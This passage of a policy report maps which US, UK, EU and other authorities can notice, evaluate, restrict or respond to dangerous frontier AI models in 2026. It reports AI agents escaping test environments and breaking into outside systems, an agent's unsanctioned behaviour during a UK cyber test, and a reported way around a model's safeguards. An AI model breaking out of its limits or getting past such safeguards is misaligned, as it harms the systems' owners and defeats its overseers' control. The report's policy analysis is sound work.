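The Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies and could combine what they know about foreign AI projects. In October 2026 Trump put the director, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, with vice chairs from the Defense Department, the federal personnel office and the FTC. According to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Clayton promised an assessment of AI risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would make it due around the end of January 2027. The group can draw on its members' agencies, but any order to a developer would still need to rest on the legal authority of one of those agencies.

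### Science and standards offices

Companies often adopt NIST's technical standards, and other agencies can write them into binding rules, but NIST does not license products or punish companies. CAISI, which is part of NIST, can learn things about an unreleased model that no regulator knows, if the developer has signed a testing agreement and honors it.

When the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, it told the centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. It did not mention loss of control, the danger that a model will act against its operators' wishes and that they will be unable to stop it easily. An agreement with a developer might still allow the centre to test for warning signs, such as a model that hides what it is doing.

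The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president and coordinates federal agencies. Its director usually also serves as the president's assistant for science and technology, one of the officials Executive Order 14409 directs to help design the benchmark and the framework. The office can influence what other agencies look for, but it has no inspectors and no authority to regulate developers. If it learned of a dangerous model, it would have to persuade the president, or an agency with suitable statutory authority, to act.

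### The Treasury, export controls and the FTC

The Treasury leads two of the tasks in Executive Order 14409, the clearinghouse for software flaws and a voluntary framework through which companies disclose their models. Its links with banks are useful because banks are obvious targets for AI-assisted hacking. The department also has older powers that do not depend on developers' consent. It administers economic sanctions, and the Treasury secretary chairs the committee that reviews foreign investments for threats to national security. These powers could stop a hostile government from buying into an AI company, but they would not prevent an American company from releasing a dangerous model to American customers.

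The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls. It sees applications to send advanced chips abroad and can refuse them. US rules also treat disclosing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so export controls can affect a company's own staff and domestic users. The June 2026 order to Anthropic showed that a restriction on foreigners can in practice take a model away from everyone. The bureau would find it much harder to use export controls against a company that bought its chips for use in the United States, employed only Americans and could reliably exclude foreign users.

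The FTC also matters because it can demand documents, while most of the other agencies must ask a developer for such information. Lau and colleagues report that the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 about recent AI security incidents, as part of an investigation into possible violations of consumer protection law. But the FTC's power has a narrow basis. It can act if a company misleads customers about a model's safety or treats them unfairly. It would have a weaker case against a developer that accurately described a dangerous model, even though the public might be in just as much danger.

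### One training run at Colossus 2

The research group Epoch AI, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), ranks Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, with an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power. Elon Musk's company xAI built it in Memphis, Tennessee. Suppose a developer uses the whole site for 90 days to train a new model. The events that follow are hypothetical, but the agencies and their powers are real.

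*Power.* The local utility and its supplier, the Tennessee Valley Authority, learn about the site first. The site's computers need almost 19 times the 50 megawatts at which FERC would classify a user as a large load. But the site is in Memphis, outside the six regions that received FERC's orders, and the Authority, a federally owned utility, runs its own transmission network. FERC would therefore learn little about the country's largest AI data centre from the proceeding that Secretary Wright started.

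At full power, the computers would use about 2 terawatt-hours over the 90 days (946 megawatts × 24 hours × 90 days). The utility could measure this very accurately without knowing whether the computers were training one model, training several smaller ones or answering questions from millions of users. Sudden swings in demand might suggest a large training run, because thousands of chips working in step can start and stop together. But the utility could not tell from them whether the model was learning to attack computer networks.

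*Chips and network links.* Commerce would not review the chip purchase, since a sale for use in Tennessee is not an export. Telecom carriers would know the site had ordered high-capacity connections. The FCC might learn of them if an outage disrupted a carrier's service, but it does not approve each private connection to a data centre. Most traffic during training also stays inside the building, where the chips exchange results with one another.

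*The model's abilities.* On day 40, the developer's own tests show that the unfinished model can find and exploit unknown software flaws. No one else knows this yet. The developer could tell CAISSI under an agreement, or it could use the voluntary framework, in which case the NSA would apply the cyber benchmark. If the developer did neither, Executive Order 14409 would give no agency the right to require a test.

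The government would have known more under Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110. That order directed Commerce to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to require reports from companies that were training very large models or had acquired very large computing clusters. A run of this size would have been a clear candidate for reporting. The government lost this information because Trump rescinded the order, not because oversight is divided among several agencies.

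Now suppose the tests also show that the model gives useful advice on making a pathogen more infectious. The NSA's cyber benchmark would not detect this. CAISI or an Energy Department laboratory could investigate if the developer gave it access. Even if both reached an alarming conclusion, neither could order the developer to stop training.

*A security breach.* On day 60 an intruder copies the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The developer may notice and call the FBI, which can investigate the theft, or CISA, which can offer help. If the developer doesn't notice, the NSA might still learn of the theft by monitoring the foreign government that received the weights. The NSA would then need to warn the company, possibly without revealing its source. The June memorandum on data centre security encourages such cooperation but doesn't require every developer to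 report a breach.

A model might also break out of its test environment and into someone else's computers. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies disclosed that month that their agents had breached outside systems during testing, including government websites. If the victim were a civilian federal agency, CISA would have a clear role. A private victim would see an unexplained intrusion and might never learn that an AI model was responsible. Either way, the agencies would probably handle the event as a cyber incident. None of them has the specific task of determining why the model ignored its limits or whether the developer should pause the run.

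### Powers by function and danger

The table below applies the five functions of oversight to cyber attacks (C), biological weapons (B) and loss of control (L). An asterisk means that the agency depends on the developer's cooperation, and a dash marks an empty cell. The entries record a role or power that an agency could use, though some agencies may lack the staff or money to use it. The table omits public health agencies, which would respond to an outbreak of disease.

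Cyber danger has by far the most entries because Executive Order 14409 concentrates on it. The government has people who could evaluate a model for biological danger, but it depends on developers to let them. Loss of control has only a few indirect entries. The release and enforcement columns are almost empty for all three dangers, and adding agencies that can only test or advise would not fill them.

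| Agency | Noticing | Evaluating | Deciding on release | Enforcing against the developer | Responding to incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERC, NERC and state utility commissions | — | — | — | — | C, on the grid |
| Energy Department and its laboratories | — | C\*, B\* | — | — | C, on the grid |
| FCC | — | — | — | — | C, for network outages |
| NTIA | — | — | — | — | — |
| NSA | C | C\* | — | — | C |
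| CISA | C\* | C\* | — | — | C |
| FBI | C and B, if it suspects a crime | — | — | — | C, B |
| Intelligence director | C and B, for foreign threats | General AI risk assessment | — | — | — |
| NIST, including CAISSI | C\*, B\* | C\*, B\* | — | — | — |
| White House science office | — | Helps design the cyber benchmark | — | — | — |
| Treasury | C\* | — | — | — | C |
| Commerce export controls | — | — | C, B and L, for foreign access only | C, B and L, for foreign access only | — |
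| FTC | C and L, after an incident | — | — | Only for unfair or deceptive practices | — |
| **Dangers that no agency clearly covers** | L, before an incident | L | C, B and L, for release to Americans | C, B and L, for release to Americans | L, unless it is also a cyber incident |

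## What happened when US agencies had to act on dangerous models in 2026?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but did not release it to the public because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Officials then argued over which part of the government should test such models. By October, the president had signed an executive order on testing, the Commerce Department had forced two Anthropic models offline, and models from three companies had broken into outside systems.

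Commerce acted against Anthropic ten days after the president opted for a voluntary system in an executive order. The official text of the order in the Federal Register is dated June 2, and *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026) dates Commerce's action to June 12. Gold's CNN report, *'It feels like early COVID'*, instead puts Commerce's action before the order.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
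|---|---|
| Early in the year | The defence secretary declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos |
| May 5 | Commerce's testing centre announces agreements with three more companies, then deletes the notice |
| May 21 | Trump cancels the signing of an executive order on AI |
| June 2 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| June 5 | Trump issues National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 |
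| June 12 | Commerce restricts Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Late June | OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| July | OpenAI discloses that a system under test broke into another organisation's system |
| August 3 | The White House announces that the voluntary framework is complete |
| September 29 | Six companies sign an accord on policing themselves |
| October 4 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force |

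### Mythos and the deleted announcement

Anthropic's Mythos model found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Attackers prize such flaws because no patch exists yet. Anthropic let vetted organisations use the model for security testing through its Project Glasswing programme.

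Anthropic did most of the oversight itself. It noticed the danger, judged how serious it was and decided who could have the model. No agency had a duty to check that judgement, and the company would not have had to pass any federal review before a general release.

The government had one way to examine unreleased models, through voluntary agreements with their developers. Commerce's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. On May 5 it announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A few days later the notice disappeared from NIST's website.

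The Next Web reported that CAISI staff were told to remove the page but not why. Gold's sources said the reason was that the White House thought the notice would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. Both accounts may be right if only some of the people involved heard the explanation.

Gold reports that the White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings between agencies. Neither account suggests that the agreements ended, so the centre may have kept testing models. But its staff would have found it harder to get their results to officials elsewhere who might need to act on them.

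### Rival plans for testing

The Next Web describes three factions within the administration. Commerce officials wanted to keep building civilian partnerships with AI companies. National security officials wanted intelligence agencies to evaluate frontier models before release, because Mythos could find and exploit flaws without human help. Pro-industry aides argued that any regulation could cause the United States to lose its lead in AI.

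The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, proposed a large evaluation centre under the director of national intelligence. The Commerce Department objected that companies would be less willing to volunteer their models to intelligence agencies. It also expected other countries to see safety testing as a weapon if those agencies ran it.

Gold reports that other officials preferred the NSA, which already worked with CAISI. Their opponents replied that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's rules for handling sensitive information would complicate the work. Some people suggested moving CAISI to another department or into the White House.

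Commerce's first objection is serious, because without a law requiring access, companies can withhold their models from a tester they want to avoid. But some tests require government secrets. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that people outside government would struggle to measure whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. He considered CAISI essential for such work, so he did not see secrecy as a reason to move testing to an intelligence agency.

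The dispute was about evaluation. None of the proposals that Gold and The Next Web describe would have settled who could stop a model's release after a bad test result.

### The cancelled signing

Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but called off the ceremony at the last minute, saying the order might weaken America's lead in AI. According to The Next Web, Silicon Valley's allies in the administration had lobbied against the order, arguing that it repeated the approach of Biden's rescinded AI order.

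Accounts of the draft differ. The Next Web, citing a text that Axios obtained, reports that it made CAISI's role official and set reporting requirements for developers of the most capable models. Politico published a leaked draft on May 22, and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the order Trump later signed as nearly identical to it. The signed order contains neither a CAISI mandate nor reporting requirements.

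The two outlets may have had different drafts. In that case, someone removed CAISI's mandate before the Politico version, and the cancellation changed little except the date. Alternatively, The Next Web's summary may have overstated what the draft would have done for CAISI. Either way, the order that took effect on June 2 left the centre without the formal role that Commerce had sought.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

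The order deals with frontier models in section 3, which is less than a page long and assigns the work as follows.

| Task | Who carries it out | Who must be consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and set the threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA | National Cyber Director, the president's science assistant, and Commerce through NIST |
| Determine that a model is "covered" | NSA director | National Cyber Director, science assistant, CISA director, and other defence officials as appropriate |
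| Design the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The same officials as for the benchmark |
| Receive early access to covered models | "The Federal Government" | No one specified |
| Help developers choose trusted partners | "The Federal Government" | No one specified |

The Congressional Research Service lists the NSA as the lead agency for the benchmark and the Treasury as the lead for the framework through which companies disclose their models. The order itself makes the Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly responsible for both tasks, with no lead agency for either and a deadline of 60 days.

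Only the designation belongs to a single official, and that provision is unclear. The three agencies are to "determine the threshold" for a covered frontier model, and the next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director. That phrase could mean the threshold, the decision on each model, or both. Under any of these readings, the director makes the final decision on part of the process.

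Commerce's role is much smaller. The three agencies must consult it when they build the benchmark and the framework, but the NSA director need not consult it about a designation. The Treasury helps to build the system but is not listed at the designation step either. The order also did not adopt the plan for a centre under the director of national intelligence, and section 3 gives that director no role.

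The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so neither biological danger nor loss of control can make a model "covered". Section 3 gives no role to FERC or the FCC, the energy and telecom regulators, but the three agencies could bring them in because the text allows coordination with "other agencies, as appropriate".

The order provides for up to 30 days of government access to a covered model before other trusted partners get it, so a company that offered three days would still be within the order's terms. The order sets no minimum period between the partners' access and a public release.

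The order also doesn't say which agency would test the model during those 30 days. The NSA is the natural candidate because it makes the designation, but "the Federal Government" could equally mean CAISI or an Energy Department laboratory. The order doesn't specify what should happen if the testers find something alarming, either.

The Congressional Research Service says the review might be too short to identify some risks. It also warns that federal systems would hold sensitive details of many companies' models, making them a target for attackers. A company considering the framework therefore has to trust both the government's intentions and its ability to protect that information.

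Section 3 cannot be used as the basis for mandatory licensing. But section 5, a set of general provisions common in executive orders, preserves whatever authority the law already gives each department. The order therefore did not stop departments from using their existing authority to impose compulsory controls on releases, and Commerce did so ten days later.

### The national security memorandum

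On June 5, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 (NSPM-11), which mainly concerns the government's own use of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The agencies must also ensure that the AI systems they adopt are reliable and controllable.

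NSPM-11 includes the energy secretary and the director of national intelligence, both missing from section 3, in joint work with industry on data centre and AI security. But the memorandum does not connect that work to the NSA director's designation of models, so an Energy Department laboratory that found a biological danger would have no set place to report it.

The emphasis on adoption had begun earlier. In May, the Defense Department announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, was therefore a customer for advanced models while the NSA was preparing to judge which ones were dangerous.

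### Two interventions in June

Coleman explains that with Fable 5, Anthropic tried to offer the public some of the abilities that had made Mythos famous, with stronger safeguards. Amazon's report of a way around those safeguards reportedly led to the export controls of June 12 and the shutdown of both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The system set out in the executive order did not exist yet, so it could not have produced this decision. Its benchmark and framework were not due until August 1. Gold describes no NSA assessment behind Commerce's action, though the order had just made the NSA director responsible for judging cyber capability. Anthropic called the government's actions overblown and said they lacked a basis in technical fact.

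Commerce had taken on deciding and enforcing, the two functions that the order left unfilled, but evaluation was the weak point. Even if a warning about a way to bypass safeguards was accurate, officials would still have had to find out how much damage an attacker could do with the bypass and whether other available models would be just as useful to the attacker.

Later in June, the White House asked OpenAI to release its most advanced model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. The arrangement resembled the one in section 3, where developers and the government choose trusted partners together, but it came roughly five weeks before the framework was due. OpenAI complied but objected that the approach was not sustainable.

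Gold reports that both disputes ended with a wide release of the models. The government handled the two release decisions differently, though they came within the same month. Commerce acted under an export-control law that it could enforce, while the White House relied on a company's agreement. The government did not publish a standard in either case that other developers could use to predict whether they would face similar action.

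### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In a separate conflict early in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from defence work. Anthropic had refused to remove restrictions that kept the military from using its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

After Commerce acted in June, two departments had penalised Anthropic for nearly opposite reasons. The Pentagon objected that the company's restrictions were too firm, and Commerce feared that its safeguards were too easy to bypass. These positions are compatible, because the Pentagon was concerned with what the military could do with the models and Commerce with what outsiders could do. But Anthropic had to answer to both departments, and no single official weighed their demands against each other.

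Anthropic worked closely with the White House while it fought the designation in court. By late summer, a federal court had ruled that the designation must be removed, although a related case was still pending. Trump had also told Axios by then that he no longer saw the company as a national security threat.

The Pentagon's action is only indirectly relevant to oversight, because it neither evaluated nor limited a danger to the public. Under section 3, Anthropic would volunteer its most sensitive models to the NSA, which is part of the department that had labeled the company a risk. Commerce officials had predicted that companies would hesitate to cooperate with intelligence agencies, and this dispute gave Anthropic a reason to do so.

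### Break-ins during testing

In July, OpenAI disclosed that an advanced system of several AI agents had escaped its test environment and broken into another organisation's system. Meta and Anthropic soon reported incidents of their own. By the end of September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had accessed other organisations' systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

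Neither Executive Order 14409 nor NSPM-11, as the Congressional Research Service summarises it, requires a developer to report such an incident to any federal office. OpenAI could have called CISA, the FBI or CAISI, each of which would have had some reason to be interested.

Other laws cover parts of the problem. California's frontier AI law, passed in 2025, requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. But its definition of these incidents centres on deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk, so a break-in that involved none of these might not qualify. A federal law from 2022 directs CISA to collect reports of serious cyber incidents from operators of critical infrastructure, so the duty to report falls on the victim, not the model's developer.

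The incidents also exposed a limit of any oversight system that focuses on the release of models. The danger in July came from a model still in testing. Section 3 allows a developer to ask about a model under development, but sets no safety rules for the developer's own tests. Gold contrasts this with research on viruses and radioactive material, where established laws and protocols govern the laboratory work itself.

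The companies still decided what to do next. OpenAI planned to stop training its models for several weeks while it made internal changes. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a late September New York Times report that the company's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the break-ins began. If the report is right, people inside OpenAI had noticed the danger in time, but no agency was entitled to hear from them.

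### The unpublished framework

On Monday, August 3, a White House official announced that the voluntary framework had been ready by its deadline. The administration would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials told a handful of companies that they would not publish it.

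Critics with very different views of regulation objected to the White House's decision to keep its evaluation framework private. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling", according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public cannot work if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, expected the secret process to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports the last two objections.

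Keeping the benchmark secret is defensible, because a published test of hacking ability could show attackers which skills the government considers most dangerous. The order accordingly classifies the benchmarking process, but it does not require the framework to be secret. A company could learn how to apply, how long a review takes and who would see its model without learning anything about the test questions.

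Secrecy also affects whether the government hears about a model. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that companies without a briefing might stay out because they knew too little about the terms. Gold found confusion even within the AI companies about which types of model the reviews would cover. Defenders of the administration told her that it was staying flexible because fixed rules could soon become outdated.

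### The September accord

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that new models could be properly evaluated. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him. The administration chose self-regulation instead. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

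The accord describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, as Mascellino sets out:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
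- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of these people.

This covers more dangers than the executive order, whose benchmark is limited to hacking. It also applies during training, which would have been relevant to the July break-in. But the auditors report their findings to the company's own board, and the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no regulatory requirements. The developer would still decide whether to release a model and be responsible for enforcing that decision.

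The accord's signatories also differ from the companies with earlier testing agreements, so each developer's commitments depended on which documents it had chosen to sign. Five companies had agreements with CAISI in May. Microsoft was one of them but did not sign the accord, while Meta signed the accord but was not one of the five.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text allows for later laws or regulations. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", according to Basu. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, presented it as evidence that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

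### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4, five days after ordering agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026), the task force is to coordinate federal work on AI and consult groups including consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

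Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group, though section 3 had left out his position. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The group is not the evaluation centre that the National Cyber Director's office proposed in the spring.

Other members include Vice President JD Vance, Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026). Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, are to advise from outside government. No member named at the launch came from the Commerce Department, which runs both the testing centre and the export controls that took Anthropic's models offline in June.

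The group's 120-day report is to cover the risks and opportunities of AI and how the government handles disclosures of security breaches, so it could answer the question the July incident raised about whom a developer should tell. However, Riley reports that the recommendations will concern how agencies can respond better under their existing powers. The group could name one office to receive reports and pass them on, but it would need Congress to require reporting where no existing law does.

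Its charter requires it to plan responses to AI-enabled threats and to prevent overregulation. Clayton rejected a coordinated slowdown in a CNBC interview shortly before his appointment, and he told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

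## How do other governments divide the work?

US officials spent the spring of 2026 arguing over whether civilians or intelligence agencies should test frontier models. Britain gave the job in 2023 to a civilian body, now called the AI Security Institute, which works closely with the signals intelligence agency GCHQ but has no power over developers. The European Union has given such power to a single office. China spreads it across several ministries that issue rules together, and South Korea gives most of it to its science ministry.

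### The British institute and its partners

The UK's AI Security Institute is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). But the ministries around it have been changing. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (October 2026), Narayan spoke as AI minister for both the Cabinet Office and a newer Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

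The AI Security Institute's main partner is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which was itself formed by a merger. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, as Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. The two bodies divide the work by skill. The institute explains that it measures what models can do, then works with organisations like the NCSC that publish advice to businesses. The NCSC also advises on the design of the institute's hacking tests. In a statement on the UK Parliament website, ministers announced a joint team on crime with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

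Commerce officials in Washington had warned that companies would hesitate to hand their models to an intelligence agency. The British arrangement partly avoids this problem because developers deal with civilian researchers, whom GCHQ's experts support in the background. Narayan told Parliament in July that developers including Google DeepMind already gave the institute recent core models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

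### What the institute reported in December

On December 1, 2026, the institute published results from its hardest hacking test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Earlier test networks had contained a weak path for models to find. The builders planted none in Zero Energy, so a model could get in only through an unintended weakness.

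| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | — | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier networks. No model had completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company until April.

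The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. The simulation had no security team watching for intruders, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were also off, so the result is a good guide to what someone could do with a stolen copy of the model or by getting past the safeguards, but a poor guide to what other members of the public could do.

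The institute tested a pre-release version from November 10 to 13. OpenAI launched the model within about a week, with the company's own "Critical" rating for cyber capability, which the institute's results supported. The institute's warning reached other parts of government quickly, and by December 2 the NCSC had told organisations to reassess their defences. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

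This kind of testing can itself cause problems. The AI Security Institute has published a report on an AI agent's unsanctioned behaviour during one of the institute's routine cyber tests. On October 1 the institute described changes to make its evaluations more secure.

### Testing without the power to compel

*Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute can't make a company hand over a model. It relies on developers' goodwill. It also can't order a company to delay a release or fix a problem. If OpenAI had refused to switch off GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards for the November test, the institute would have had to attack the safeguards first or give up on measuring the model's full ability.

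This was a deliberate choice. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. The minister, Clark (2025), replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. This approach works reasonably well for a recruitment tool or a medical device, because a regulator already supervises the user. But a model that escapes from its developer's test environment has no user for a regulator to supervise.

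The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, found the UK's AI model testers technically excellent but disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). It wanted a dedicated regulator that could demand access and set conditions for release. This is partly a complaint about fragmentation, because the people with the technical knowledge work separately from those with regulatory powers.

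The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put more weight on powers that nobody holds. Its report *Guardrails for growth*, published on November 18, 2026, identifies ten gaps, including the lack of statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting, controls on training and internal use, and a power to stop a dangerous model. Merging the institute with every British regulator would not fill any of these four gaps.

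Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October the government tabled a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. This power would be hard to enforce against a company with no British staff, though a developer that wanted British customers would have a reason to comply. The institute might also lose some of the goodwill it has relied on if the government compelled companies to cooperate.

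### Ofcom, Ofgem and the regulators' forum

Ofcom regulates British telecoms, broadcasting and online safety. Under the Online Safety Act 2023 it can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. These penalties concern illegal content and content harmful to children, so they do not cover a model's ability to break into networks.

Separating the tester from the regulator can also leave harmful content unaddressed. In a Commons debate in May 2026, the MP Anneliese Dodds complained that the institute's pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. The minister pointed to new powers to bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content, according to the transcript at Westminster Brief. This response extended regulators' powers but did not change who tests models.

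Ofgem, the energy regulator, is no better placed than FERC in the United States to learn about the models inside a data centre.

Four British regulators, Ofcom and the authorities for competition, data protection and financial conduct, coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a standing meeting whose members keep their own powers. The forum is useful when, for example, a privacy rule conflicts with a competition rule. But it cannot issue orders, and neither Ofgem nor the AI Security Institute is a member. Even together, its members have no authority over the release of a frontier model.

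### The European Union's AI Office

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides oversight between the European Commission and national authorities. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most AI products, such as software that ranks job applicants. If one company makes both the model and the product, the AI Office can supervise the product too.

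The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer must also test the model, protect it from theft, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

The hypothetical training run at Colossus 2 shows how early this could alert the government. Suppose the site has 500,000 chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they would perform about 3.9 × 10²⁷ calculations, nearly 400 times the threshold. A developer that planned to sell the model in Europe would therefore know before training started that it had to notify the AI Office. Under the US order, the same developer could have a dangerous model by day 40 and not be required to tell anyone.

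The AI Office can demand documents and access to a model, and the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show compliance, covers hacking, biological and other weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. One office is thus responsible for all three dangers, whereas US agencies divide that responsibility unevenly.

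These powers arrived in stages. The duties on developers have applied since August 2, 2025, according to a comparison of 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026). The Commission's power to enforce them, including with fines, began a year later, so it was only four months old at the start of December 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027, to comply. The product rules have a separate timetable, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those for high-risk uses to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of product.

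The EU's AI Office does not approve models in advance, so a developer may launch first and face a recall later. A recall is of limited use once people have downloaded a model's weights. The AI Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is doubtful that the duty to report incidents would cover every break-in by a model still in testing.

Unlike Britain's institute, the AI Office can enforce rules as well as evaluate models, but it also lacks the institute's ties to the security services. The Act leaves national security to the member states, and the EU has no signals intelligence agency of its own. To find out how a model compared with the best state hackers, the AI Office would need help from a national service that had no general duty to give it.

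### Germany's choice of the Bundesnetzagentur

Each EU country had to name its national authorities by August 2, 2025. Germany missed the deadline. In February 2026 its cabinet approved a bill giving the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network agency, which already regulates telecoms, electricity, gas, post and railways.

The choice had practical advantages. The agency already had engineers, experience taking unsafe radio equipment off the market, and a role coordinating the EU's rules for online platforms. Using it was also quicker than founding a new authority. Germany's data protection authorities had wanted the job, and some critics doubted that an agency under the economics ministry would be independent enough. To address this concern, the bill creates an independent chamber inside the agency for sensitive uses of AI such as policing and border control.

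The bill would still divide supervision among several authorities. The financial regulator BaFin would supervise AI in the financial services it already regulates, and existing product-safety authorities would remain responsible for products such as machinery. The Bundesnetzagentur would coordinate them and give companies a single place to ask questions.

The agency regulates both power grids and telecom networks, which the United States splits between FERC and the FCC. Combining the two does almost nothing for oversight of frontier models, since neither kind of regulator can see what a model is able to do. Even if an official at the agency found out, the AI Office in Brussels would still be responsible for supervising the model. At best, the agency could pass on a tip about a large data centre whose owner had failed to give notice of a model.

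Germany's consolidation of oversight should help more with ordinary AI products. But however Germany arranged its own agencies, an authority investigating a product might still have to ask the AI Office to obtain information about another company's underlying model.

### China's joint rules

Five Chinese bodies matter most for frontier AI:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China supervises online content and the generative AI services that companies offer to the public.
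- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the technology industry and telecoms.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology deals with research policy and research ethics.
- The Ministry of Public Security runs the police and investigates computer crime.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning commission, guides investment in computing and the spread of AI through the economy.

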